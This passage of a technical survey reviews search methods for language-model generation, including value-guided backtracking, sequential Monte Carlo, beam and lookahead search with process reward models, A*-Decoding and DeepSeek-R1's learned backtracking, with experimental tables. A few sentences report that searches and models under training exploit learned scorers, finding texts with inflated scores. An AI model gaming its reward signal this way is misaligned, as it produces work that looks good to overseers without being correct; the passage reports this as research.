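Rohatgi and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-0.5B write test cases for the append function, one per prompt. A parser checked the finished tests, so every method returned only valid ones. The error in the distribution of list lengths, measured against valid tests from the model itself, was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step sampling. The difference is about a quarter, or a little over two standard errors. VGB did slightly worse on the mix of numbers and strings and slightly better on the share of distinct tests (37.4% against 37.0%), but both differences are small enough to be noise.

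VGB produced more valid tests than step-by-step sampling when the scorer's input was an average of the model's internal states over all the tokens so far. This advantage disappeared when the input was only the state at the last token, possibly because that state mostly reflects recent tokens.

The task of avoiding the letter "e" needed no trained scorer. The program assumes that each remaining token has a fixed chance α of being free of "e", so a prefix without the letter has the value α raised to the number of tokens still to come. Step-by-step sampling with these values is the same as masking every token that contains "e". It produced one text about a party where someone wants to buy "hamburgars", a spelling forced by the mask.

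VGB behaves differently because it can go back. If S is the share of the model's probability on next tokens without an "e", the chance of deleting the last token works out to

α / (α + S)

With α = 0.1, the chance of going back is 12.5% when the model has plenty of suitable words (S = 0.7) and 67% when almost all the likely words contain an "e" (S = 0.05). The program therefore goes back mostly where masking would force an improbable word. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini more often rated VGB's texts as more coherent than masked ones, for α from 0.1 to 0.5. A larger Qwen model also gave VGB's texts higher probabilities.

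### Many drafts in parallel

VGB's steps must run one after another, which makes it a poor fit for hardware that processes many texts at once. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on VGB, ask whether parallel drafts can give similar guarantees. They study sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which TreeCoder also includes. In each round, SMC extends N drafts by one token and weights each by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws N drafts in proportion to the weights, copying some and dropping others.

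They prove that the distance between the output and π* is at most

H × √(C × (D + 1) / N)

where C is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any next token, and D measures the scorer's average error and is zero if the values are exact. SMC needs only H rounds, but it may need many drafts. For 100 tokens with C = 2 and exact values, the formula requires two million drafts to guarantee a distance of 0.1. That is a worst-case figure, and in their experiments the error fell steadily as the number of drafts rose from 2 to 128.

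Even with exact values, SMC needs many drafts where step-by-step sampling would need only one, because whether SMC keeps a draft depends on the other drafts. Golowich and colleagues propose a variant in which the program accepts or rejects each extension separately, and with exact values this works with a single draft. They also prove that with inexact values, any method that selects drafts without using scores from later positions needs more drafts as texts get longer. Whether lookahead could remove this need is an open question.

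### When one good answer is enough

The theory so far concerns sampling in the right proportions, but in mathematics a user usually wants one correct answer and does not care how often the model would reach it by each route. Golowich and colleagues tested whether their theory still predicts success in this setting. They ran SMC with 32 drafts and a process reward model on 500 mathematics problems, and on the vast majority it was at least as accurate as the best of 32 independent answers.

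On ten of the problems, they then varied how sharply the reward model's scores separated good steps from bad ones. Settings that made the value estimates less accurate often led to more correct answers, the opposite of what the theory predicts for sampling. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively. Sharper scores also remove some correct ones, which harms sampling but matters little to someone who needs only one correct solution.

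A program looking for one good answer should not always keep the highest-valued prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example that uses strings of random bits, here 20 bits long. Every string that begins with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A string that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a first bit of 0 is therefore 1/1,024, half the average after a first bit of 1. A beam search with exact values and up to 512 beams drops every prefix that begins with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling from π* gets a reward of 1 a third of the time, so a few attempts are likely to find it. Beam search does better in other problems, and Rohatgi and colleagues call the two approaches incomparable when only the reward matters.

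Accurate sampling is usually a slow way to find one answer, though. To get 100 letters without a c, a program can redraw each letter until it is not a c, which takes about 150 draws, while VGB would take about 10,000 steps even with exact values. Azarmehr and colleagues show that VGB is a special case of their model of search. Their optimal strategy never discards a state that improves on the one before, while VGB with exact values deletes good tokens half the time because it also has to visit the other valid texts.

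## Search over reasoning steps against independent sampling in mathematics

Mathematics should suit search over partial text because a solution splits naturally into steps, and a wrong step usually spoils everything after it. Best-of-N finishes every solution, including those that went wrong in the first line, while a search can drop them early and use the saved tokens on better ones. In the Game of 24, this let Tree of Thoughts solve more puzzles than 100 complete chains of thought did. Unlike in that puzzle, a program can't check the answer to most mathematics problems while the model is working. Researchers know the answers to their test problems, but the search has no access to them, so it depends on a scorer.

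The usual scorer is a process reward model (PRM). As with other value functions, developers can train a PRM without human labels, by teaching it to predict how often the language model's completions of a partial solution reach the right answer. Best-of-N uses the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, while a tree search uses it after every step to decide which partial solutions to keep.

### Lookahead search and beam search in 2024

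*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics, using solutions written by a version of Google's PaLM 2. A PRM trained on human labels was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N, probably because the labeled solutions came from a different model. Snell and colleagues therefore trained their own PRM on PaLM 2's completions.

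They tested three methods:

1. Best-of-N writes N complete solutions.
2. Beam search samples N first steps, keeps the best N/M of them, and samples M next steps from each survivor, which gives N candidates again. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four prefixes and samples four steps from each. It continues until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.
3. Lookahead search works like beam search but delays the judgement. Before scoring a step, the program has the model write up to k more steps with greedy decoding. The PRM scores the end of this rollout, and the step at its start gets the score. The program then discards the simulated text.

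At the end of all three methods, the program adds up the PRM scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Lookahead search evaluates a reasoning step by generating the steps that might follow it, much as NeuroLogic A*esque looks ahead when choosing words. The PRM's scores should be more accurate when they reflect how a step turns out, but the rollouts use extra tokens. Snell and colleagues count one complete solution as one unit, so beam search with N candidates uses N units, and lookahead search with rollouts of k steps uses N × (k + 1). With k = 3, a budget of 64 units allows 16 candidates for lookahead search and 64 for beam search.

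At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at larger budgets, up to 256 units, it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because its rollouts use part of that budget and partly because a stronger search is better at finding texts whose PRM scores are too high. The search sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and sometimes solutions of only one or two steps.

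The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. More aggressive search mostly amplifies the PRM's mistakes on problems the model usually solves anyway, but it can help the model find a correct solution when those are rare.

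If the program picks the best method for each level of difficulty, 16 units can do nearly as well as best-of-64. The 16 units don't include the work of finding out how difficult a problem is, which took 2,048 solutions per problem in these experiments.

### A test on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 23 problem sets, from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the reasoning steps, and the PRM that its developers released with it scored them. Each step ended at a blank line.

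| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Best-of-8 ranked first, although beam search generated two and a half times as many tokens and MCTS eleven times as many. The differences at the top were small, and a statistical test across the 23 sets found no significant difference between best-of-8 and either beam search or MCTS. Greedy search, which keeps a single prefix, was slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8. However, it used a third fewer tokens, and the study did not test best-of-5, which would have used a similar number.

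MCTS falls behind best-of-8 mainly on one problem set, the science and mathematics questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, where it got 31.7% right against 74.0%. Cinquin and colleagues do not explain the low score, which may come from a fault specific to the multiple-choice format. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, so even there MCTS at best ties with a method that needs a small fraction of its tokens.

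Search also looks better on the hardest problems. Two of the sets each contain 30 problems from AIME, an American competition. On these 60 problems, the percentages correspond to 9 correct answers for best-of-8, 14 for beam search and 15 for MCTS. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on only 13 problems, so beam search and MCTS solved some that even perfect selection among the eight would have missed. The sample is small and the searches generated more text, but the direction agrees with the 2024 result for difficult problems.

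Greedy best-first search did badly because it reached a complete solution only 53% of the time. It always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix in the tree. Scores tend to drop at some point in a long solution, so a likely reason for the failures is that the search keeps returning to short prefixes whose scores have not yet dropped. A version that reduced the disadvantage of longer prefixes reached only 48.1% accuracy.

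Cinquin and colleagues also tried to choose the number of candidates more cleverly. Their program samples next steps until another sample is no longer worth its price. If m is the best PRM score so far, f is the score of the next sample, and c is the price of a sample, the program continues as long as

average of max(0, f − m) > c

Suppose the best score so far is 0.8 and the next sample has a one in four chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores below 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so the program stops if the penalty per sample is 0.05. The distribution of f is unknown in advance, so the program estimates it from the scores seen so far. This method reached 70.5% with a fixed penalty and 71.4% with a penalty that rose during the search. Greedy search also did not improve when the number of candidates rose from 6 to 20, which suggests that the scorer is the bottleneck.

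Two further measurements support this. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, but the PRM chose a correct one on only 72.7%. The PRM was also less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. The average solution had just under ten steps, so a search first discards partial solutions at roughly that earlier point. MCTS may have kept up because it used only the scores of finished solutions.

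The correlation also fell on problems from a different dataset than the PRM's training data. For the last step's score, it was 0.71 on MATH, the source of the training data, and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

The study covers only one model and one PRM, though Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results wherever a PRM has the same weaknesses.

### Why a wider search can choose an overrated step

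Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give a mathematical account of how scorer errors affect a beam search. Suppose that the search must choose among n candidate steps, only one of which is right. The scorer gives each candidate its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the right step is better than the wrong ones by an amount Δ. Any particular wrong step is unlikely to get a large error in its favor, but the luckiest of many wrong steps probably does. The highest score among the wrong steps exceeds their true quality by about

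σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

The right step therefore stands out only if Δ is larger than this. Solving for n gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8.4 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

The limit is conservative, and Dalal and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the safe width. When Δ = σ, the formula implies that four candidates are too many, but the right step still gets the highest score about 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. As long as Δ is positive and the errors are random, choosing by score does better than choosing at random for any number of candidates. Search can lower accuracy only if the errors are systematic, so that the scorer regularly favors a certain kind of wrong step.

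They tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Their beam search keeps k prefixes and samples k next steps from each, so a width of 4 means choosing among 16 candidates. They used two scorers. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text, so that unsurprising texts score high. It needs no training. The other is Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on completions. The table gives the share of correct answers:

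| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The same search helped all three models with the PRM and none with perplexity. The gains with the PRM are about two standard errors each. The losses with perplexity are at most one and a half standard errors, so the evidence that search hurts with perplexity is weaker than the evidence that it helps with the PRM.

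Mistral's answers to biology questions suggest systematic errors. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases in which a single chain was right and the search with a width of 4 was wrong. The wrong path consistently had the better perplexity score, meaning that the model assigned it a higher probability than the right one, and a wider search had more chances to find such paths. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the scores of the two best candidates also differed by less than 0.1, so the choice between them was close to random. Such narrow margins are an easy warning sign to check, because a developer can measure them without knowing the right answers.

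The experiment shows that the scorer matters, but not that search beats best-of-N. The baseline was a single chain, whereas search at a width of 4 generates 16 candidates for every step, about as much text as 16 independent chains. The tests also stopped at that width, where a single subject took about a week on one GPU, so they didn't find the point at which widening the search with the PRM stops helping.

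*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured how much PRMs overestimate a partial solution's chance of success. The model completed each partial solution many times, and the share of correct completions was compared with the PRM's prediction. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the predictions were off by an average of about 10 percentage points on the 500 MATH problems and 35 points on AIME problems, where they were nearly always too high. The PRM's input does not identify the model that will continue the solution, so the PRM cannot lower its estimate for a weak one.

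Uniform optimism does no harm to a beam search. If the PRM overrates every prefix by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. It does matter when a program uses the scores to decide how much to search. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 90 for p = 0.05. The original process reward model (PRM) overestimated p, so the program made about one attempt per problem instead of 64, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 46.7% of the problems instead of 64.4%. Park and colleagues then retrained the PRM's last layer to predict a range for p and used the low end of that range. With this change, the program used 36% of the 64 attempts and solved 62.2%.

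### Tree of Thoughts strategies on a token budget

A search also has to be able to use the computation it is given. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two tree searches with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem. They call a method inelastic if a larger budget does not lead to more search and better answers. They measured this by comparing the tokens each method used with its budget and recording why each search stopped.

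DPTS, a form of MCTS, explores freely until it has found five finished solutions, then continues only with branches that look better than the best of them. SSDP saves tokens by merging similar steps. If two steps from the same parent have a semantic similarity above 0.75, it keeps one and permanently discards the other.

The table gives the share of problems on which each method finished at least one solution, right or wrong:

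| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

With 3,000 tokens, DPTS gave no answer to about three quarters of the MATH problems because it spread its tokens over many branches before completing any. Its results improved with more tokens. With Llama 3B, its accuracy on MATH rose from 23.4% at the smallest budget to 45.5% at the largest.

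SSDP used about 2,000 tokens on average whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 available, because it ran out of branches to extend. On GSM8K with Llama 3B, it ran out on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems at the smallest budget, and accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% at every budget. With Llama 8B, SSDP solved about 57%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model gives different steps more similar representations, so the fixed threshold of 0.75 merges steps that do not belong together. On MATH, SSDP finished solutions to more problems with larger budgets.

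Merging similar steps is meant to reduce redundant search. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, another 2026 paper, notes that candidates for the same step are often near-duplicates, so a search that samples a fixed number of them wastes computation. But SSDP cannot recover a branch it has discarded, even with more budget, much as the breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts cannot return to a state it has dropped.

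The study has no best-of-N or single-chain baseline, which is a serious omission. With Llama 8B, SSDP solved 47.8% of the 500 MATH problems at its smallest budget, about 2,000 tokens. In two other studies, a single chain of thought from the same model solved about 47% of the same problems, using an average of 581 tokens in one of them. Prompts differ between the studies, but these results suggest that the tree search used more tokens without improving accuracy at that budget.

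### Searches that did better than best-of-N

Chatziveroglou (2025), in *A*-Decoding*, applies the A* algorithm to reasoning steps. The program keeps a list of all unfinished prefixes, repeatedly extends the one with the lowest f = g + h, and stops as soon as it reaches a finished solution. The estimate h is 1 − r, where r is the PRM's score between 0 and 1. The path cost g grows whenever h falls:

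g(new) = g(old) + max(0, h(old) − h(new))

Under this rule, f adds up all the drops in the PRM's score along the way and gives no credit for rises. When the score rises by 0.1, h falls by 0.1 and g grows by 0.1, so f does not change. When the score drops by 0.1, h grows by 0.1 and g stays the same, so f grows by 0.1. The search therefore prefers a prefix with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65 to one with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The first prefix's score never dropped, although its latest score is lower. Having few drops is evidence of a correct answer only to the extent that the PRM is accurate.

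Unlike beam search, this method can go back to any prefix on its list. To limit the size of the tree, it accepts only the first five prefixes to arrive at each depth, whatever their scores.

Chatziveroglou used the same PRM as Cinquin and colleagues but generated the solutions with four other models. The table shows results on the 500 MATH problems, where the baselines generated 64 solutions. Particle filtering is another name for sequential Monte Carlo, and here it uses the PRM's scores as weights.

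| Model | One attempt | Best of 64 | Particle filtering | A*-Decoding | Tokens, best of 64 | Tokens, A*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 30,783 | 35,365 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 35,150 | 37,567 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.2% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 38,558 | 28,307 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 33,344 | 23,037 |

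With the Llama models, A*-Decoding clearly beat best-of-64 but used slightly more tokens. At a smaller budget with Llama 8B, it reached 70% accuracy using about 8,000 tokens, while best-of-N needed about 17,000. With the Qwen3 models, best-of-64 was more accurate, but A*-Decoding used fewer tokens. On 30 AIME problems, A*-Decoding solved four with Llama 1B and best-of-64 solved one, but with Qwen3 8B, A*-Decoding solved nine and best-of-64 solved eleven. When Chatziveroglou tried a smaller PRM with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 problems, accuracy was much lower at every budget.

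Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, use a different kind of estimate. A value function predicts the average outcome from a prefix, but a program that will make many attempts and keep the best one should care about the best outcome. If the high scores from a prefix follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

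μ + σ × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal values, about 2.5 for N = 100. A prefix with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 then has an expected best score of 0.85, while one with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 has 1.0. The second prefix is the better one to extend 100 times, although its average is lower.

The program writes several 100-token openings, completes each one several times, estimates μ and σ from the highest scores, and uses the rest of its budget on the most promising opening. On the 2024 AIME problems, with 1,000 attempts per problem, the best scores from Llama 1B added up to 120.2 with this method and 92.9 with best-of-N. For Qwen2.5 7B, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1.

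Those scores come from a reward model, so they show that Li and colleagues' method finds texts the model rates higher, but not whether more of the answers were correct. Snell and colleagues had found that a search can find higher-rated texts and still return worse solutions.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) reports that its search was consistently more accurate than both best-of-N and beam search on the MATH problems. The tests used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two process reward models, and budgets from 4 to 256 candidate paths.

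### A guarantee for beam search, and what it assumes

Beam search also has theoretical support. If a problem has one correct answer and the model writes each correct token with probability p, the number of attempts best-of-N needs grows exponentially with the answer's length.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove that a version of beam search can avoid this growth. Their program has no access to the model's probabilities, so it samples N next tokens after each prefix and estimates each token's probability from how often it appears. It then keeps the b prefixes with the highest estimated probability, and a reward model chooses among the finished texts.

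When ordinary beam search draws few samples in this setting, it can overrate improbable tokens. A very improbable token that happens to appear once in N samples gets an estimated probability of 1/N, which is far too high, and several such tokens can crowd out the correct prefix. In a case constructed by He and colleagues, the number of samples needed per prefix grows with 1/p². Their variant first removes all tokens that appear less often than some threshold. For answers of a given length, the number of samples needed per prefix then grows only slightly faster than 1/p. Across all prefixes, the total number of samples grows with at most about the cube of the answer's length, rather than exponentially.

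The proof depends on an assumption called prefix competitiveness. At every length t, the correct prefix's log probability must exceed that of every other prefix of the same length by an average of at least κ per token, for some constant κ > 0. This is a very strong condition because it also applies to prefixes that differ from the correct one only in the last token. The earlier terms then cancel, so the correct last token's log probability must exceed that of any alternative by at least κ × t. With κ = 0.1, the correct 50th token must be at least about 150 times as probable as the next most probable token.

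Under this assumption, the correct token is always the model's most probable one. A program that can read the model's probabilities would therefore find the answer with greedy decoding, without a search. The guarantee is useful only for a model that returns samples without probabilities. It does not cover the cases that motivated Tree of Thoughts, in which the model's most probable first step is wrong. He and colleagues show that their result requires the assumption, because without it the search can lose the correct answer no matter how many samples it takes. They also name the assumption as the main limitation.

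The guarantee has a second gap, because the part of the error bound that comes from the reward model making the final choice can still grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In the paper's simulations, which used a fairly accurate reward model, beam search held up much better than best-of-N as answers got longer. The advantage was largest when a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time and shrank when the success rate was 30%.

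### What separates the studies

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure computation. Snell and colleagues count complete solutions, Cinquin and colleagues count generated tokens, and several others count candidate paths. None of these counts includes the scorer, which matters most when a small model generates the text and a large one scores it. Llama 1B with A*-Decoding came close to the accuracy of a single answer from Llama 70B (64.4% against 65.2%). By a rough count of two operations per parameter per token, the small model's 35,365 tokens take about 70 trillion operations, and the 7B PRM takes about 500 trillion to read them once. The large model's 391 tokens take about 55 trillion, so the search uses about ten times as much arithmetic.

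A developer who can run a 7B scorer can also run a 7B model to write the solutions. In tests by Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 79.9% of the same problems in a single attempt.

Scorer quality explains the contrast between perplexity and the PRM, and the drop with a smaller PRM in A*-Decoding. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. Scorers are still improving, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a PRM that slightly beats the Qwen team's PRM at best-of-N, although the Qwen team's PRM had additional large-scale training on individual steps. But scorer quality cannot explain why A*-Decoding beat best-of-64 with Llama and lost to it with Qwen3, because the PRM was the same in both cases. Cinquin and colleagues also used this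 PRM and found no benefit.

Park and colleagues again used the same PRM but changed the model that wrote the solutions. Their tests allow a direct comparison on the 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N wrote 64 solutions, and beam search kept 8 prefixes with 8 candidates each, so both generated about the same amount of text. The last two models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

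| Model | One attempt | Best of 64 | Beam search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% | +1.4 |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% | −12.2 |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% | −3.6 |

For ordinary models, beam search was slightly ahead with equal compute, most of all for the weakest model. A*-Decoding shows the same trend, with search ahead by 13 points for Llama 1B and about 4 for Llama 8B, but slightly behind for the two Qwen3 models. Differences of one or two points on 500 problems are within the noise. The trend matches the 2024 finding that search helps on problems the model rarely solves, since a problem that is hard for Llama 1B may be easy for Qwen3 8B. When a model solves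 a problem in four out of five attempts, 64 attempts almost always include a right answer, so search can add little.

The R1-trained models are an exception, because they do worse with beam search even though a single attempt often fails. These models try an approach, find a mistake and start again within a single solution. A PRM that gives higher scores to tidy solutions may mark down a step that the model would have corrected two steps later, and beam search then discards it. Park and colleagues do not test this explanation, but one of their results fits it.

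An adaptive version of beam search samples fewer next steps from each prefix when the recalibrated PRM predicts success. When it samples only one step per prefix, it drops nothing, and the eight solutions continue independently. This version used 40% as many generations as the full search with the R1-trained Llama 8B, and accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4%. With the R1-trained Qwen 7B, it used 37% as many, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4%. With less interference from the search, both models solved more problems than the best of 64 independent attempts did.

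## Backtracking written into the model's own reasoning

The R1-trained models that did worse with beam search were probably already searching within one chain of thought. The only record of such a search is the text the model has written so far, because no outside program keeps a tree.

### A search in a single text

Countdown is the general form of the Game of 24, with a target that changes from puzzle to puzzle. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a tiny example, in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must make 10:

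1. 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 3 and 10. These give 13 or 7, so the search goes back to the start.
2. 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 or 1, so the search goes back again.
3. 2 + 3 = 5 leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10.

Tree of Thoughts would keep these states in a separate program, but a reasoning model writes all three attempts one after another, including the dead ends. The model proposes the steps, judges them and decides where to resume. To go back, it writes the earlier state again, because it can't delete text it has written. As with the reset tokens used for safety, the rejected text stays in the context and affects every later token. This can stop the model from repeating a mistake, but it can also mislead the model.

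### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model. They first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any human-written reasoning. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, gives each one a reward r, and turns the reward into an advantage:

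advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more probable and the others less probable. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, so nobody has to score the individual steps or reward backtracking. The model still learned to check its work and try another approach after a failure.

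R1 also learned to write longer reasoning for harder problems. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and a vote among 16 of its answers barely improved that rate.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to independent answers being unable to build on each other. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero. V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems, and R1-Zero 77.9%. Even this gap reflects the effect of all the training, not just backtracking.

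Parallel attempts still help when a model can backtrack within a chain, because R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. On the same AIME problems, a single chain was right 79.8% of the time, and a majority vote among independent chains raised this to 86.7%. At least one of 64 chains was right on 90.0% of the problems, so the vote was right on nearly all the problems that any chain solved.

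### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search and step scores

The DeepSeek team also tried to improve its model with MCTS, following AlphaGo. They prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps, and a value model guided a search over those steps. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

This didn't work at scale, for two reasons. First, there are far more possible texts than chess positions, so the team limited the number of branches at each node, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guides every step, and it was difficult to train one accurate enough to judge individual steps. AlphaGo's success had depended on a value model that kept improving from cycle to cycle.

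They also decided against process reward models for training. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. A language model under training also learns to exploit a learned scorer, so the scorer has to be retrained repeatedly.

The negative result concerns training, and Guo and colleagues report no figures for it. They say MCTS can improve answers when a program runs it with a value model trained beforehand, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. They also caution that their failures don't prove the methods can't work. A later paper by other researchers, *DeepSearch* (2025), builds MCTS into reinforcement learning, but picks the next node by comparing all the leaves it could still expand instead of walking down from the root each time.

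### Backtracking against independent attempts

R1's training changed many things at once, so it is hard to judge from R1 whether a model should learn to search in its own text or just learn to give good answers. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) isolated this question by training very small models from scratch on two games.

For each game, a conventional program solved a large set of puzzles by depth-first search. The backtracking model learned from complete records of these searches, including the dead ends, while the direct model learned only from the correct solutions in those records.

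| | Countdown, four numbers | Sudoku, about 20 of 81 cells given |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to reach a solution | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Puzzles in the backtracking model's training data | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
| Share of puzzles the conventional search solved | 57% | 98% |
| Parameters in the main models | 17 million | 38 million |
| Better model at equal compute | direct | backtracking |

Each test used 200 new puzzles. The backtracking model wrote one long chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote many short solutions. The direct model got credit for a puzzle if any of its solutions was right, which is fair because a program can easily check solutions to both games.

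Qin and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of arithmetic operations instead of equal numbers of tokens. This matters because a model relates each new token to all the tokens before it, so long texts cost more per token. They estimate the cost of a text of T tokens as

L × (a × T + d × T × (T + 1) / 2)

where L is the number of layers in the network, d is the size of its internal representation, and a is the fixed cost per token in each layer. For the Countdown model, L is 8, d is 512 and a is about 2.2 million. One chain of 4,096 tokens then takes about 107 billion operations, and 32 separate solutions of 128 tokens take about 74 billion. The chain costs about 45% more for the same amount of text.

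On Countdown, the direct model won at every budget. On Sudoku, the backtracking model won, although its lead shrank as the budget grew.

### Two reasons why backtracking lost on Countdown

The first explanation is that the backtracking model copied a mediocre search. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong final results each method reached before the right one. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first program. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, and the puzzles it could solve with few mistakes overlapped little with the program's. It was not trained on examples of search, so it could find better ways of choosing the numbers.

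As model size increased from 3 to 144 million parameters, the direct model kept improving on Countdown, but the backtracking model didn't. Its 17-million-parameter version already solved 102 of the 200 puzzles (51%), close to the 57% that the program had solved in the training data. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but the mixed model still didn't beat the direct one.

The second explanation is that the model wrote too much. The search records spell out every step, including the last, which a model can probably work out without writing it down. Qin and colleagues trained another model on records that left out the last step. It solved 124 of the 200 puzzles and did about as well as the direct model at equal compute, but it missed 19 of the 102 puzzles that the original model had solved.

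Neither explanation accounts for the reversal on Sudoku, which they attribute to the depth of the search tree. A Sudoku needs dozens of decisions, and a solution written straight through fails if any guess is wrong. A model that can backtrack has to redo only the part that depends on the wrong guess.

To test the effect of depth, the researchers changed it in both games. In a stacked version of Countdown, the player had to reach an intermediate target with four numbers and then the final target with four more. The direct model's lead over the backtracking model shrank, and in some cases it fell behind. In an easier Sudoku with ten more cells filled in, the backtracking model's lead narrowed for the 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a 17-million-parameter model was unclear.

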